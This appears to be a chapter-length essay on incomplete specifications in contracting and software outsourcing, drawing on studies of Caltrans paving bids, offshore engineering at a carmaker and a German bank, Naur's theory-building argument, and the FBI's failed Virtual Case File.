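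An auction gives contractors little reason to have that conversation. Suppose one bidder sees a flaw in the plans that will lead to a change worth $1 million in profit, and the others miss it. That bidder can afford to ask for less than the others and will probably win, as long as it doesn't mention the flaw. *Auctions versus negotiations*, a theoretical paper from 2017, makes the related argument that negotiation gives contractors better reasons to reveal possible design improvements early. Public bodies can seldom negotiate instead. In the same part of California, they put 97 per cent of their building projects out to competitive bidding.

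In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimate the "adaptation costs" caused by gaps in highway paving contracts for Caltrans, California's transport department. If a crew has to lay extra gravel, the gravel and labour are ordinary production costs. Adaptation costs are everything on top of that, such as idle workers, rescheduled deliveries, haggling and lawsuits.

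No invoice lists these costs, so Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007) inferred them from bids, in a draft that covers 414 contracts and 1,938 bids. Caltrans engineers estimate how much asphalt, pavement and so on a job will need, contractors bid a price per unit for each item, and the lowest estimated total wins. Experienced contractors can often tell that the plans will change. If a contractor expects an extra dollar of profit from changes, competition should push its bid down by a dollar. But for some kinds of change, bids were about two dollars higher for each dollar that Caltrans later paid. Those changes must have cost the contractors more than they brought in, and the contractors had raised their bids to cover the difference.

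In the published study, adaptation costs were 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid, or $75,000 to $140,000 on a $1 million contract. Contractors' profits from market power and private information were much smaller. A client who looked only at its change orders would miss most of the adaptation costs, because contractors raise their bids to cover the problems they expect, and the client pays the higher price whether or not those problems occur.

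The draft also has some evidence on opportunism. A contractor that expects a job to need more asphalt and less pavement than the engineers estimate can raise its price for asphalt and lower its price for pavement, so that its total bid stays the same but its final payment goes up. In one illustration, this earns an extra $20,000 on a bid of $715,250. Contractors did this, but only slightly. When an item overran by 10 per cent, its unit price was about a quarter of 1 per cent higher. Caltrans can reject lopsided bids, which probably discourages the practice. The estimate of adaptation costs does not separate genuine disruption from haggling, so it does not show how much of the 7.5 to 14 per cent would remain if both sides cooperated perfectly.

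Costs were lower in Texas. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2015) estimate that changes to highway projects there raised contractors' costs by 4 to 6 per cent before the state sharply cut its spending on change orders in the mid-2000s, and by closer to 1 per cent afterwards. The cost of gaps evidently depends on how a client manages them as well as on how many there are. But the state could have cut its spending by planning better or by refusing changes it needed, and only better planning would be a clear gain.

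### Fixed price or time and materials in software

In software, time-and-materials contracts take the place of cost-plus. Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2003), in *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, studied 93 projects by a leading Indian contractor, 55 at a fixed price and 38 on time and materials. Uncertain requirements, team size and resource shortages all helped explain which type of contract a project had, and the type of contract significantly affected the contractor's profit. In *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan (2008) report that contractors have on average earned more from time and materials, and ask whether contractors would therefore prefer it for every project.

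So requirements affect the choice of contract in software, as Bajari and Tadelis would expect. But all 93 projects came from one company, and we can't tell from its profits whether clients got what they needed. A contractor might earn more on hourly contracts because it took on harder work, or because clients had trouble checking the hours.

Some theoretical work supports a fixed price for simple projects. *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing* models quality, delivery time and later support, and finds that fixed-price contracts often suit simple software even though they are relatively inefficient. *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010) argues that a fixed price motivates an offshore contractor to work more efficiently, which is the reason Bajari and Tadelis gave for construction. The tool-hire program is simple by most standards, and the change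 order for Sundays cost only £150.

Evidence on what clients gained is less favourable to fixed prices. In a survey of Norwegian software professionals about their most recent projects, fixed-price projects were less successful at delivering benefits to the client, as were projects where the client chose the contractor largely for its low price. Finishing on time, on budget and with the specified functions was a poor predictor of client benefit, as one would expect if specifications often leave out what matters.

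The contract may not be the only cause of these problems. A client that insists on a fixed price may also pick the cheapest bidder and then take little interest until delivery, and either habit could cause them. *Direct and indirect connections between type of contract and software project outcome* (Jørgensen, Mohagheghi and Grimstad, 2017) examines the difference between what a contract does by itself and what tends to come with it. An experiment that randomly assigned contracts to similar projects would be more convincing, but few clients would let a researcher choose how they pay for their software.

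### How far paving resembles software

The only careful estimate in these studies of what incompleteness costs comes from asphalt paving, and there are good reasons not to apply it to software. Paving is predictable. In the 2007 draft, the engineers' cost estimate alone accounted for almost 99 per cent of the variation in bids. A typical contract had 33 items, and much of what went wrong was a difference in quantity, such as 26,752 tons of asphalt where the plan said 25,000. The shop's specification, by contrast, left out Sundays entirely, and the programmer could not have added a margin to the price for a problem that neither side had thought of.

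Software is cheaper to change than a road in some ways. Nothing has to be dug up, and the calendar of closed days took an afternoon. But changes to software still involve disruption and haggling. A team that has moved on to other work has to come back, remember how the program works and test it again, and it still has to agree a price. Bajari and colleagues were measuring these costs, and there is no obvious reason for them to be lower for software than for roads.

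Gaps are also harder to notice in software. When a paving crew finds soft ground under the road, work stops and both sides know they have a problem. The late-fee program ran without reporting an error, and would have overcharged every customer whose hire ended on a Saturday until somebody looked at a bill. The assumption that the client finds the gap in time fails here, so more rules are worth writing down. Hidden gaps also strengthen the case for iterative development, in which the client tries out working parts of a program while the rest is still unwritten.

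## What the client knows and the contractor does not

Unlike the client in Tirole's model, who has to search for a fault in the design, the owner of the tool-hire shop already knew about the Sunday closing but had never put it into words.

How hard it is to pass knowledge on depends on its kind. Explicit knowledge is already in words or figures, like the fee of £10 a day. Implicit knowledge is not yet in words but could be, like the closing day. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder cannot fully put into words. After fifteen years, the owner may be able to hear that a customer has mistreated a drill, and still be unable to describe the sound well enough for a new assistant to recognise it. Laboratory scientists have the same difficulty with techniques that take a practised hand. (A question the client has not yet decided is a separate matter, because there is no answer to pass on.)

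How widely the knowledge applies also matters. Client-specific knowledge concerns one client's business, systems and habits, so a contractor has to learn it again for each client. Professional knowledge is useful everywhere. Clients tend to assume that a qualified contractor already has it, but at one large carmaker this assumption was wrong.

### A carmaker's engineers in India

Leonardi and Bailey (2008), in *Transformational Technologies and the Creation of New Work Practices*, studied a US-based carmaker that opened a centre in India in 2003 to do engineering tasks for its centres in other countries. The tasks came from performance engineers, who find out how a vehicle will behave, for example in a crash. They once did this mainly with real cars, but increasingly they build a computer model from the designers' drawings and test that instead. Building a model might take only hours, and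 an engineer in Mexico or the United States could send the job to India as a set of files.

The carmaker owned the Indian centre, so it was not a contractor, but the engineers who sent it work were in much the same position as clients. The case also rules out several common explanations for poor results. The Indian engineers had the same type and level of university education as their colleagues abroad, worked for the same firm, and were fully competent with the same software. But they lacked experience. They were younger and had spent less time at the company. Most had grown up in families without a car, and many had never driven one.

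American managers expected the arrangement to need little explanation because they thought that someone with an engineering degree and skill with the software could understand a colleague's model, and that a brief request form could supply any other information needed.

To see what happened instead, the researchers spent 10.5 months watching engineers at work in the three countries, noting details as small as the commands they typed. They interviewed 53 engineers, nine managers and the three coordinators who handled the American tasks. They then surveyed everyone in Mexico and the United States who had sent work to India, and 118 of the 122 responded. By luck, a manager at each of the two sites had kept a log over the same two years. The logs covered 163 tasks and recorded how long the sender had spent on each.

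### Five kinds of extra work

The researchers identified five practices that had developed around the tasks. The first was defining requirements, which took far more than filling in a form. Engineers can build several different models from the same drawings, and the right one depends on the test. For a frontal crash, an experienced engineer models the front of the car in detail and the rear coarsely, to save computing time. The senders found they had to explain which model to build, what it was for, and what to change if certain results or errors came up.

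One engineer in Mexico started with the standard form, but the jobs always came back with problems. E-mails followed by phone calls worked better. Slides with pictures of earlier models and arrows pointing to the features that mattered worked best, but the engineer said they took "a hell of a lot of time". One reason, Leonardi and Bailey point out, is that an engineer writing instructions has to think of every problem that might come up, rather than just deal with the ones that do, as when doing the job personally.

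The second practice was monitoring progress by phone and e-mail, because the senders could not see the work or open the unfinished files. The third was fixing what came back. In one case, a coordinator opened a model meant for a frontal crash test. The model divided the car's surface into a mesh of small shapes, and a finer mesh gives more precise results but takes longer to compute. The Indian engineer had used five-millimetre shapes even on the rear door, where the test did not need that detail, so the computation would have taken far too long. The coordinator expected to spend three or four hours coarsening the mesh, and remembered explaining the point before.

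Another Indian engineer modelled the fuel system on one side of a truck, then saved time by using the software's mirror function to produce the other side. The model came back with two filler pipes and two fuel doors.

The software's automatic checks could not detect a technically sound model that was wrong for its purpose. The two models, like the late-fee program, ran without an error, but the missing knowledge was different. Nobody outside the shop could be sure how it counted Sundays, while any experienced crash engineer knows where a mesh should be fine, and most drivers know how many fuel doors a vehicle has. The researchers could not tell instructions written in Mexico from those written in the United States, which suggests that both groups were explaining their profession rather than their own office. An Indian engineer who learned the rule about meshes could use it on every later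 crash model.

The senders could put most of this knowledge into words, but there was an enormous amount of it. Leonardi and Bailey compare the senders' position to the "common-sense problem" in artificial intelligence, the difficulty of spelling out every basic step for a person or machine with no experience of the activity.

### What the coordinators hid

In Mexico, the engineers did all this extra work themselves. In the United States, the three coordinators did most of it and added two practices that nobody in Mexico had taken up. They found out how busy the Indian centre was and timed new jobs to suit. They also compared each finished job with the request and sent it back to India if it fell short. The American engineers therefore saw few mistakes, and they rated the arrangement's quality, speed and time savings much higher than their Mexican colleagues did.

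The coordinators had come from Indian consulting firms that did the work before the centre opened. They had to sell their firms' services then, and they hid mistakes from the American engineers partly out of habit from that time. This is the only point in the case where a conflict of interest seems to have kept information from someone who could have used it. The managers did not know how much the coordinators did either, and were working to abolish the role, which they considered superfluous.

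The Indian engineers liked the Mexican arrangement better. Their questions for an American engineer had to go through a coordinator, who was not always an expert in the task, and the answers came back the same way. They could ask the Mexican engineers directly why a colleague had built a model in a certain way, and they learned from the answers. The Mexican engineers also gave them larger jobs, expecting an average task to take 125.6 hours, compared with 49.7 hours for the American engineers.

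Across both countries, the senders logged an average of 4.5 hours of communication and nearly 5.5 hours of rework per task. They expected the average task to take about 77 hours, so this added roughly an eighth. The Mexican engineers logged significantly more than the Americans, but their tasks were also two and a half times as long, which probably explains some of the difference. The logs leave out the coordinators' hours, so they understate the extra time the American arrangement took. Since all the Indian engineers were relatively inexperienced, the study cannot separate the effects of inexperience and distance.

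A German manufacturer of car parts had similar trouble with work it had chosen for being routine. *Emerging capability or continuous challenge?* (Manning, Hutzschenreuter and Strathmann, 2012) draws on 43 interviews at the firm, which had moved mould design to its sites in Eastern Europe. The firm believed it could write orders so clear that nobody would need to ask about them, and it planned to send everything by e-mail. But even standard orders led to questions. The German engineers often had only a rough idea of which results they would accept, so the designers had to change their work several times.

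Managers at the foreign sites began to translate orders, explain them and check on progress, and headquarters later created the post of "interface manager" for this work. One manager in Slovakia travelled to Germany at least twice a year to keep communication going. The manager estimated that communication ran smoothly just after a visit, but fell to 90 per cent of that level after a month and perhaps 80 per cent after two.

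### Six projects at a German financial firm

With an outside contractor, the client pays a price and also bears costs of its own. Companies that send work abroad for the lower wages often overlook these, which is why people call them the hidden costs of offshoring. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs Between Software Projects Offshored to India*, examined them in six projects of a large German financial company. They conducted 27 interviews, mostly with the client's staff but also with the contractors', and sorted the client's extra costs into four kinds:

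- specification and design, which means working out and describing what the software must do and how to structure it
- knowledge transfer, which means teaching the contractor's staff about the business and its existing systems
- control, which means checking the contractor's work
- coordination, which means fitting the two sides' people and tasks together.

Explaining the business to a contractor can partly replace writing out the rules, and vice versa. The shop owner could explain to the programmer how the shop runs and leave the programmer to work out the rules. Or the owner could teach less and write more, listing every rule so that the programmer could follow them without understanding the business.

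The researchers expected both to cost more when a project needed a lot of client-specific knowledge, and the six projects generally fit this expectation.

| Project | Client-specific knowledge needed | Client's extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High |
| New billing system for corporate payments | High | High |
| Maintaining a payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
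| Maintaining a foreign subsidiary's payment software | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining systems for corporate customers' access | Medium | Low |
| New web portal with market information | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The current-account project had the most serious problems. The contractor was to replace two systems that the client had built up over almost thirty years. They contained business rules that the client's own business unit no longer knew about, and the documentation was enormous but had gaps. The client had thought that the contractor could work out the rules by analysing the old programs with its own software tools. That failed, and the client's staff had to explain the systems, help design the new one and fly to India to help with testing. The plan had been for the contractor to do 60 per cent of the work, but according to a manager on the client's side,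 it did 30 per cent and the client did the rest.

Four outside consultants wrote detailed specifications for the payment platform at the start, but the client's staff still spent a lot of time explaining the system. The project manager estimated that 60 per cent of the relevant knowledge was on paper and the rest was in people's heads.

The project with the lowest costs, maintenance of the customer-access systems, had two advantages. The client could document most of the processes, and the contractor's project leader had worked for the client and already knew how its systems fitted together. The project was also the only one of the six billed for time and materials, and the only one without complaints about quality. This is consistent with Bajari and Tadelis's argument that gaps cost less to repair when the client reimburses costs, but the leader's experience could explain the result just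 as well.

### Ignorance or opportunism

Dibbern and colleagues compared two explanations for the client's costs. According to transaction cost economics, a theory of why firms buy some things and make others, a client checks on a contractor mainly to guard against opportunism. The other explanation is that a client would have to check even an honest contractor, because the contractor does not know the business. The interviews mostly supported the second explanation. In the two projects with the highest costs, the client considered the contractor's staff highly motivated. The software fell short because the staff did not understand what the client needed, and the client spent more time finding their errors.

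Staffing was the exception. The client complained that many of the contractors' staff came straight from university, and that in most of the projects people kept leaving. One contractor said it would start a project with experienced specialists and later replace them with less experienced local staff. Dibbern and colleagues regard this as opportunism if the contractor does not tell the client before signing. Turnover also worsened the contractors' lack of knowledge. In the billing project, one person learned a great deal about the client's business and then left, so the client had to start teaching again. Under a fixed price, a contractor can profit by moving its best people to other work, while the client pays to train their replacements.

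Several of the German staff also complained that the Indian teams did not ask questions when they failed to understand something, and blamed this on culture. One contractor's representative disagreed and thought culture was never a problem. Young employees who are new to a project may hesitate to admit confusion to a client in any country. The client responded by having the contractor's team explain the material back, which revealed misunderstandings that had gone unnoticed when the team only listened to a presentation.

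These findings rest on judgement more than measurement. Nobody at the company had tracked the hours its staff spent on the projects, and one manager recalled working days of 14 to 16 hours that were not included in any calculation. Two of the researchers therefore used interviews to grade each project's costs as low, medium or high, and the company's project managers later agreed with the grades. But the researchers used the same interviews to grade the need for client-specific knowledge. A manager who had been through a miserable project may well have described the system as unusually complicated and the costs as high.

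Hidden costs are also less common than these cases might suggest. Larsen (2015), in *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring*, surveyed Danish and Swedish companies about their latest move of work abroad. Of 224 moves, 27.6 per cent cost more to carry out than the company had expected, 60.3 per cent cost about as much as expected, and 12.1 per cent cost less. Most involved production work such as assembly, which probably needs less explaining than software. Some companies may also have missed extra costs if, like the German one, they didn't record their own staff's hours.

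Larsen also found that a bad cost estimate hurt performance less when a company had separated the task from the rest of its work, with written procedures for the points where the two met. It hurt more when the work relied on continual contact between the two sites. This seems to contradict the experience of the German parts manufacturer, which solved its problems with more contact. However, tasks that need little background knowledge are the easiest to separate, so the separated tasks may have gone better because they were easier.

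### Why questions take longer at a distance

In an office, people fill many gaps in a specification without noticing. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus cite an earlier study in which software developers averaged 75 minutes of unplanned conversation a day. They also cite research showing that once engineers' offices are about 30 metres apart, they talk almost as rarely as people whose offices are many miles apart.

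Their own study covered two departments of a telecommunications company, each with sites in several countries. They used records of requests to change the software, which showed when work on each change began and ended. In the first department, a change took about five days on average when everyone involved was at the same site, and 12.7 days when they were at two or more. In the second, which made a different product, the averages were seven and 18 days. In both departments, changes involving several sites took about two and a half times as long as those done at one.

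A survey in the first department gives some idea of the cause. People had to wait for information, a discussion or a decision about twice a month, and they waited about as often for colleagues at their own site as for those at other sites. But the average wait was 0.9 days for someone at the same site and 2.4 days for someone at another. In the change records, work across sites also involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. This does not prove that distance caused the whole delay, because managers did not choose at random which changes to spread over several sites. Some changes may have been spread over two sites because they were difficult and needed experts from both.

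The wait matters for incomplete specifications because it can lead programmers to guess instead of asking. A programmer who can get an answer across the desk will probably ask whether Sundays count, but one who expects to lose two days may not. An earlier case study by Herbsleb and Grinter suggests that such guesses can cause problems when the work is combined. The hardest part of the project they studied was putting together the pieces that different sites had built, and they attributed this largely to the loss of informal conversation.

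### Naur's argument about documents

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that better documents can never fully solve this problem. In his view, programmers mainly produce their own understanding of the program, which he called a theory, and the code and documents are secondary. A programmer who has the theory is better able than a reader of the documents to explain how each part of the program relates to what it deals with in the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program when someone wants something new.

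Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. Under a contract, the first group gave the second the full code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. When the second group proposed ways to make the extensions, the first group saw at once that, in several important cases, its proposals made no use of features already in the compiler and would have spoiled the design with patches. The first group could suggest simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without such advice. About ten years on, a member of the first group learned that the original structure was still visible, but that the later additions had made it useless.

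Peter Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from documents alone, and that newcomers must work alongside people who already have it. If those people have all left, he thought a new team might do better to throw the code away and start again.

One can object that the compiler does not show what Naur wanted it to show, because the documents discussed at length the features that the second group overlooked. The knowledge was explicit, and the readers failed to find it or to see that it mattered. That is a serious problem, but better organisation, worked examples or a review of early proposals might solve it. Programmers also maintain, perhaps slowly and clumsily, a great deal of software whose authors left long ago, so "impossible" is too strong. Much of the knowledge that looks tacit is only implicit, and people can write it down if they take the trouble, as the Mexican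 engineer did with slides and arrows.

Naur's argument is more convincing as a claim about how long it takes to put knowledge in writing. The engineer's slides worked, but they took a long time to make and covered one kind of task. In the compiler case, a short review by people who understood the design caught mistakes that hundreds of pages had not prevented. A client with a fixed amount of time may therefore do better to write somewhat less and spend the time saved answering questions and looking at early work. This isn't possible when nobody has the theory any more, as with the forgotten rules in the German current-account system, where the old code was the best record left.

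### When delegation pays

All these costs belong in the decision whether to delegate a piece of work at all. Delegation pays when

D > S + P + C + R

where D is what it would cost the client to do the work itself, S is the cost of specifying it, including explanations and answers to questions, P is the contractor's price, C is the cost of checking the result, and R is what the client spends on rework. A client that cannot do the work at all, like the shop owner, can take D as the cost of the next best option, such as hiring someone.

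Companies that move work abroad for cheaper labour tend to compare D with P. The current-account project shows how misleading this can be. Suppose, with invented figures, that the project needs 1,000 days of work, that a day costs €600 in Germany, and that the contractor bases its fixed price on €200 a day. Doing everything in-house would cost €600,000. If the contractor does 60 per cent of the work, as planned, its price is €120,000 and the client's own 400 days cost €240,000, which saves €240,000. If the client ends up doing 70 per cent, its own days cost €420,000. The contractor's fixed price is still €120,000, so the saving shrinks to €60,000.

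The rule also implies that a task can be too small to delegate. The carmaker's engineers logged about ten hours of communication and rework per task. Suppose a sender's hour costs £60, the receiving engineer's costs £20, and both would need the same time to do the task. A 50-hour task then costs £3,000 to do at home and £1,600 to send away (£1,000 for the work and £600 for the sender's ten hours). But a ten-hour task costs £600 at home and £800 to send away. The two options cost the same at 15 hours.

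If each piece needed ten hours of attention, splitting the 50-hour task into five would therefore cost £4,000, more than doing the whole job in-house. A smaller piece should need less explanation and correction, and the gain from splitting depends on how much less. If the client has to explain the same background every time, explaining a piece takes almost as long as explaining the whole task. An AI agent may do the work for almost nothing, but the client still has to specify and check each piece.

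Training can pay for itself over a series of tasks. Suppose the sender spends 30 hours training an engineer in India, at a cost of £1,800. If each later task then needs four hours of the sender's attention instead of ten, the client saves £360 per task and recovers the cost after five tasks. If the engineer leaves after three, the client has lost £720. For this reason, Leonardi and Bailey suggest that a company should start with direct contact between the engineers, even though it takes up the senders' time, and bring in coordinators once the receiving engineers have learned the work.

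R is the hardest cost to estimate, because a client can correct only the mistakes it finds. Anyone who looks at a truck with two fuel doors can see that something is wrong, but the shop's late fee looked right until a customer returned a sander on a Monday. An owner who had estimated the costs the week before would have put rework at zero.

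## Requirements that surface only once work has begun

The owner of the tool-hire shop could have told the programmer about Sundays on the first day, but not about some other requirements, which the owner did not have yet or had no way to notice.

Suppose the owner tries the new booking screen at the counter on a busy morning. The phone rings halfway through a booking, and the program has no way to set one booking aside and start another. The owner used to just move down a line in the paper ledger, and never thought of that as something a booking system had to do.

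Building the software can also expose a conflict between two things the client asked for. The owner wants to let customers extend a hire whenever they like, and also wants every reserved tool on the shelf by opening time. Both requests sound reasonable, and the programmer notices the conflict only when writing the code for extensions and deciding what happens if a customer wants to keep a drill that somebody else has booked.

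The business may also change during the project. If the shop starts collecting tools by van in the second month, some will come back late because the van was late, and the late fee that was fair in the first month will become unfair.

### Why building changes the specification

Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, responded to claims that a specification should be complete before programming starts. They gave two reasons why specifying and programming have to mix.

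The available technology may force a change to the specification. If a programmer stores a list in a fixed block of memory, the list can only grow so long, and the specification has to cover what happens when it is full. Their main example is a machine that slides packages down branching pipes into bins. The obvious specification is that every package reaches its own bin, but the switches between the pipes take time to turn. A package that follows another too closely may therefore go the wrong way, and the specification has to allow for that.

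The work may also reveal something worth adding. A programmer who needs a search command for a text editor may find an existing routine that also accepts wild cards, which are symbols that stand for any letters. The client never asked for wild cards but may well want them once they take almost no extra work to include.

"Inevitable" is a little strong. An engineer who knew the switches could have predicted the stray packages without building anything, so that example mainly shows that the writer of a specification needs to know the machinery. The wild card example is more convincing, because nobody could have known what would be easy to add before choosing the routine.

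### The case for specifying first

Some clients cannot safely learn from an early version. A fault in the first version of a pacemaker or a railway signal may kill someone, so the engineers have to work out beforehand what could go wrong. A precise specification also lets people work separately. One programmer can use a part without knowing how it works inside, another can build it without knowing who will use it, and either can replace their own work without disturbing the other's.

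Formal methods take this furthest. Engineers write the specification in a mathematical language and prove, usually with a computer's help, that the properties they care about follow from it. Unlike a test, which tries only some cases, a proof covers every case the assumptions allow. Writing this way also forces decisions. A formal rule for the shop's late fee has to give an amount for every combination of due date and return date, so its author cannot leave "late" vague. The author would probably also find the clash between extensions and reservations, because no program can satisfy both rules when two people want the same drill.

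A proof still depends on the facts it starts from. A formula that counts calendar days gives an answer for every pair of dates, but it always charges for Sundays. The owner also wouldn't learn anything from it about the phone ringing at the counter.

Berry and Wing (1984) suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. They noticed that good software had come both from writing a specification and then implementing it, and from building a prototype and then writing the final program. In both methods, someone thinks carefully through the problem twice, and Berry and Wing propose that this may matter more than anything else about the methods. If they are right, the choice depends on what the client is likely to have missed. Careful specification is good at finding contradictions, while a prototype is good at finding needs that people notice only in use.

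### How often companies report missing requirements

The Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE) project has surveyed software organisations in several countries about such problems. Its questionnaire has 35 questions and covers the problems, their causes and their effects, according to *Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems* (2016). *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports that 31 of the 74 participating organisations in Brazil, or 42 per cent, had problems with incomplete or hidden requirements, and the same number had problems with requirements that were too abstract. Incomplete or hidden requirements were also the top problem in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), which draws on 228 companies in ten countries.

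These figures show that the complaint is common, but they count organisations, so they do not mean that 42 per cent of projects have the problem. They also rest on what people say about their own work. After a project fails, the contractor may prefer to remember that the client hid a requirement, while the client may prefer to remember that nobody asked about it. A count of missing requirements would not measure the damage either. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* cites earlier research in which a fairly small set of requirements strongly affected whether projects succeeded. A project that outsiders investigated can provide evidence of who missed what, and of the consequences.

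### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In 2001, the FBI still kept its official case files on paper. Its agents had to go through 12 screens to upload one document to the electronic system, according to *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. That June, the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to put a modern web interface on five old programs. The contract was cost-plus, with an award fee that depended on SAIC's performance.

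After the attacks of September 11, the FBI dropped the web interface and asked for an entirely new case management system, the Virtual Case File. The House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005) found that the FBI kept the same contract and contractor, although SAIC had won the work because of its plan for the web interface.

FBI agents and SAIC's engineers spent the first half of 2002 working out what the system should do. They produced 800 pages of requirements, which Goldstein (2005), in *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?*, calls deeply flawed. By November, FBI officials thought the requirements were good enough to build from, though one official later described them as "abstract requirements". The FBI was redesigning its procedures at the same time. Its intelligence work was also growing, but the system's design was already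 well under way and did not cover it.

SAIC had agreed to finish in 22 months, after which the whole FBI would switch to the new system at once. To meet the deadline, it had eight teams build different parts in parallel. In written evidence for the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005), SAIC complained that agents would look at what the developers had built, reject it and ask for something else. Each change, SAIC said, affected related parts of the software. FBI officials told the House investigators that they had only given "useful clarifications". One FBI manager estimated that the scope of Trilogy, the larger modernisation project that included the system, grew by about 80 per cent.

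The contract did not specify how the FBI would decide whether to accept the work. FBI officials declined to write formal criteria, and another official summed up their attitude as "I'll know it when I see it".

### The rejected delivery

SAIC delivered the first version in December 2003. The FBI listed 17 deficiencies and did not accept it. SAIC replied that some of the deficiencies were new requirements, and that it had only meant to deliver a draft for evaluation. It pointed to a contract change that listed the period of performance as "to be determined". The federal office that managed the contract for the FBI called that wording an administrative error and insisted that a finished version had been due.

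The same office then divided the 17 deficiencies into 65 separate issues, and ruled that 20 were changes to the requirements and the other 45 were faults for SAIC to fix. By this count, the contractor was responsible for about 70 per cent of the issues. But the office worked for the client, and the count gives a trivial label the same weight as a serious flaw. One of the original 17 was that a field called "State" should read "State/Province/Territory". As with the programmer and Sundays, the question is whether SAIC should have thought of suspects' foreign addresses without being told.

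SAIC estimated that finishing the first version would take another year and $56.5 million. Only $4.7 million of that, about 8 per cent, was for changes. Most of the rest was for work SAIC had already agreed to do, although earlier changes may have been one reason it was unfinished.

In March 2004, FBI staff ran invented cases through the system from opening to closing and found about 400 problems. They did not show SAIC the list because they didn't want the contractor to think these were the only problems left. SAIC could have used the list, but by then the FBI was treating it as a bargaining tool.

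Some of the faults had little to do with the FBI's specification. Engineers whom the FBI brought in found that one server's backup sat directly below it, so a single spilled can of soda could destroy both, a risk no client should have to tell a contractor to avoid. SAIC admitted to the Senate that it had not properly enforced common coding standards across its eight teams, and that it should have warned the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, that the plan was too ambitious. Mueller accepted part of the blame as well. According to the Office of the Inspector General, fifteen managers had come and gone in key posts in about three years, including five permanent or acting chief information officers.

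An independent reviewer recommended throwing the software away and starting again with commercial products, and the FBI ended the project in March 2005. The FBI had set aside $170 million for it. Mueller counted $53.3 million in equipment and services the FBI could still use and $12.2 million unspent, which left a loss of $104.5 million.

Most of this looks like ignorance and bad management rather than opportunism. But the contract gave SAIC little reason to resist changes or slow down a bad plan, since the FBI paid for the work either way and missed milestones affected only the award fee.

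One small part of the system did reach users. In mid-2004, the FBI and SAIC agreed on a fixed set of requirements for software that would let supervisors approve documents electronically, with acceptance criteria and points at which the FBI could stop the work. SAIC delivered it on time that December, and both sides agreed that it did everything the FBI had asked for. The trial cost about $17 million. Yet in the FBI's own evaluation, about 70 per cent of the users saw more deficiencies than benefits. The fixed requirements had made clear what SAIC had to deliver, but they didn't match what the agents needed.

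### Whether late fixes cost a hundred times more

Cases like this seem to confirm an old rule that a mistake in the requirements costs up to a hundred times more to fix late in a project than at the start. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind this rule in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*. Nearly every citation they followed led back to *Software Engineering Economics*, Barry Boehm's 1981 book, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. Boehm's data showed a much smaller increase for small projects. One later paper listed nine sources for the rule, but only Boehm's book had real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

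Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had logged their time in minutes. A typical requirements defect took 13 minutes to resolve if the team found it while reviewing the requirements, 10 minutes in the first tests of the code, 33 minutes when the team combined the parts, and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. Such differences were not statistically significant, except for a threefold rise in the time to resolve defects that dated from the planning stage.

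The researchers do not conclude that the rule is always false, and their data have important limits. All the teams used the same disciplined method, which includes frequent reviews, and half had six people or fewer. Times also varied so much that a real twofold or threefold increase could easily have gone undetected. The most important limit is that the data stop before the software goes into use, and a developer's 24 minutes exclude time spent negotiating a price, dealing with an angry customer or working with wrong fees that nobody notices for months.

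How much a client should write down depends on the size of the increase. If adding a requirement later costs a hundred times as much as writing it down at the start, then under the earlier rule the client should write down anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being needed. If it costs three times as much, the threshold is 33 per cent. A client who believes the old figure will specify far too much for a small program that is easy to change.

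### What the CHAOS figures measure

Even taken at face value, the first CHAOS report, from 1994, does not show that bad requirements sink most software projects. People who make that claim often cite the CHAOS reports, which come from the Standish Group, a US consultancy. The 1994 report classed 16 per cent of projects as successful, 31 per cent as cancelled, and the rest as late, over budget or short of features. Incomplete requirements were the most common reason given for cancellation, but they made up only 13 per cent of the answers, barely ahead of a lack of user involvement.

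There are good reasons to doubt the Standish survey. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold (2006) compared its average cost overrun of 189 per cent with those in other surveys, which were about 33 per cent. They also noted that Standish had asked executives to share stories of failure, which is a poor way to find typical projects.

Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objected to the report's definition of success, which depends only on how well a project matches its original estimates of time, cost and features. A company that doubles all its estimates will do well by this measure. A contractor that delivers exactly what the specification describes will also do well, even if the client can't use the result. A project that drops a useless feature halfway through will not.

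### Building in stages

Late requirements are normal in iterative development, because the client uses each working part before the two sides decide what to build next. The owner of the tool-hire shop might start with just the booking screen, and would find out about the phone before the programmer had built anything on top of that screen.

The FBI's agents also reviewed unfinished work and repeatedly asked for changes, but this didn't help. They were judging parts of a system that nobody could yet use on a real case, and all of it had to be ready on the same day. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, thought it "essentially impossible" for even experienced developers to foresee every requirement in detail. It recommended prototypes, more time for testing and gradual deployment.

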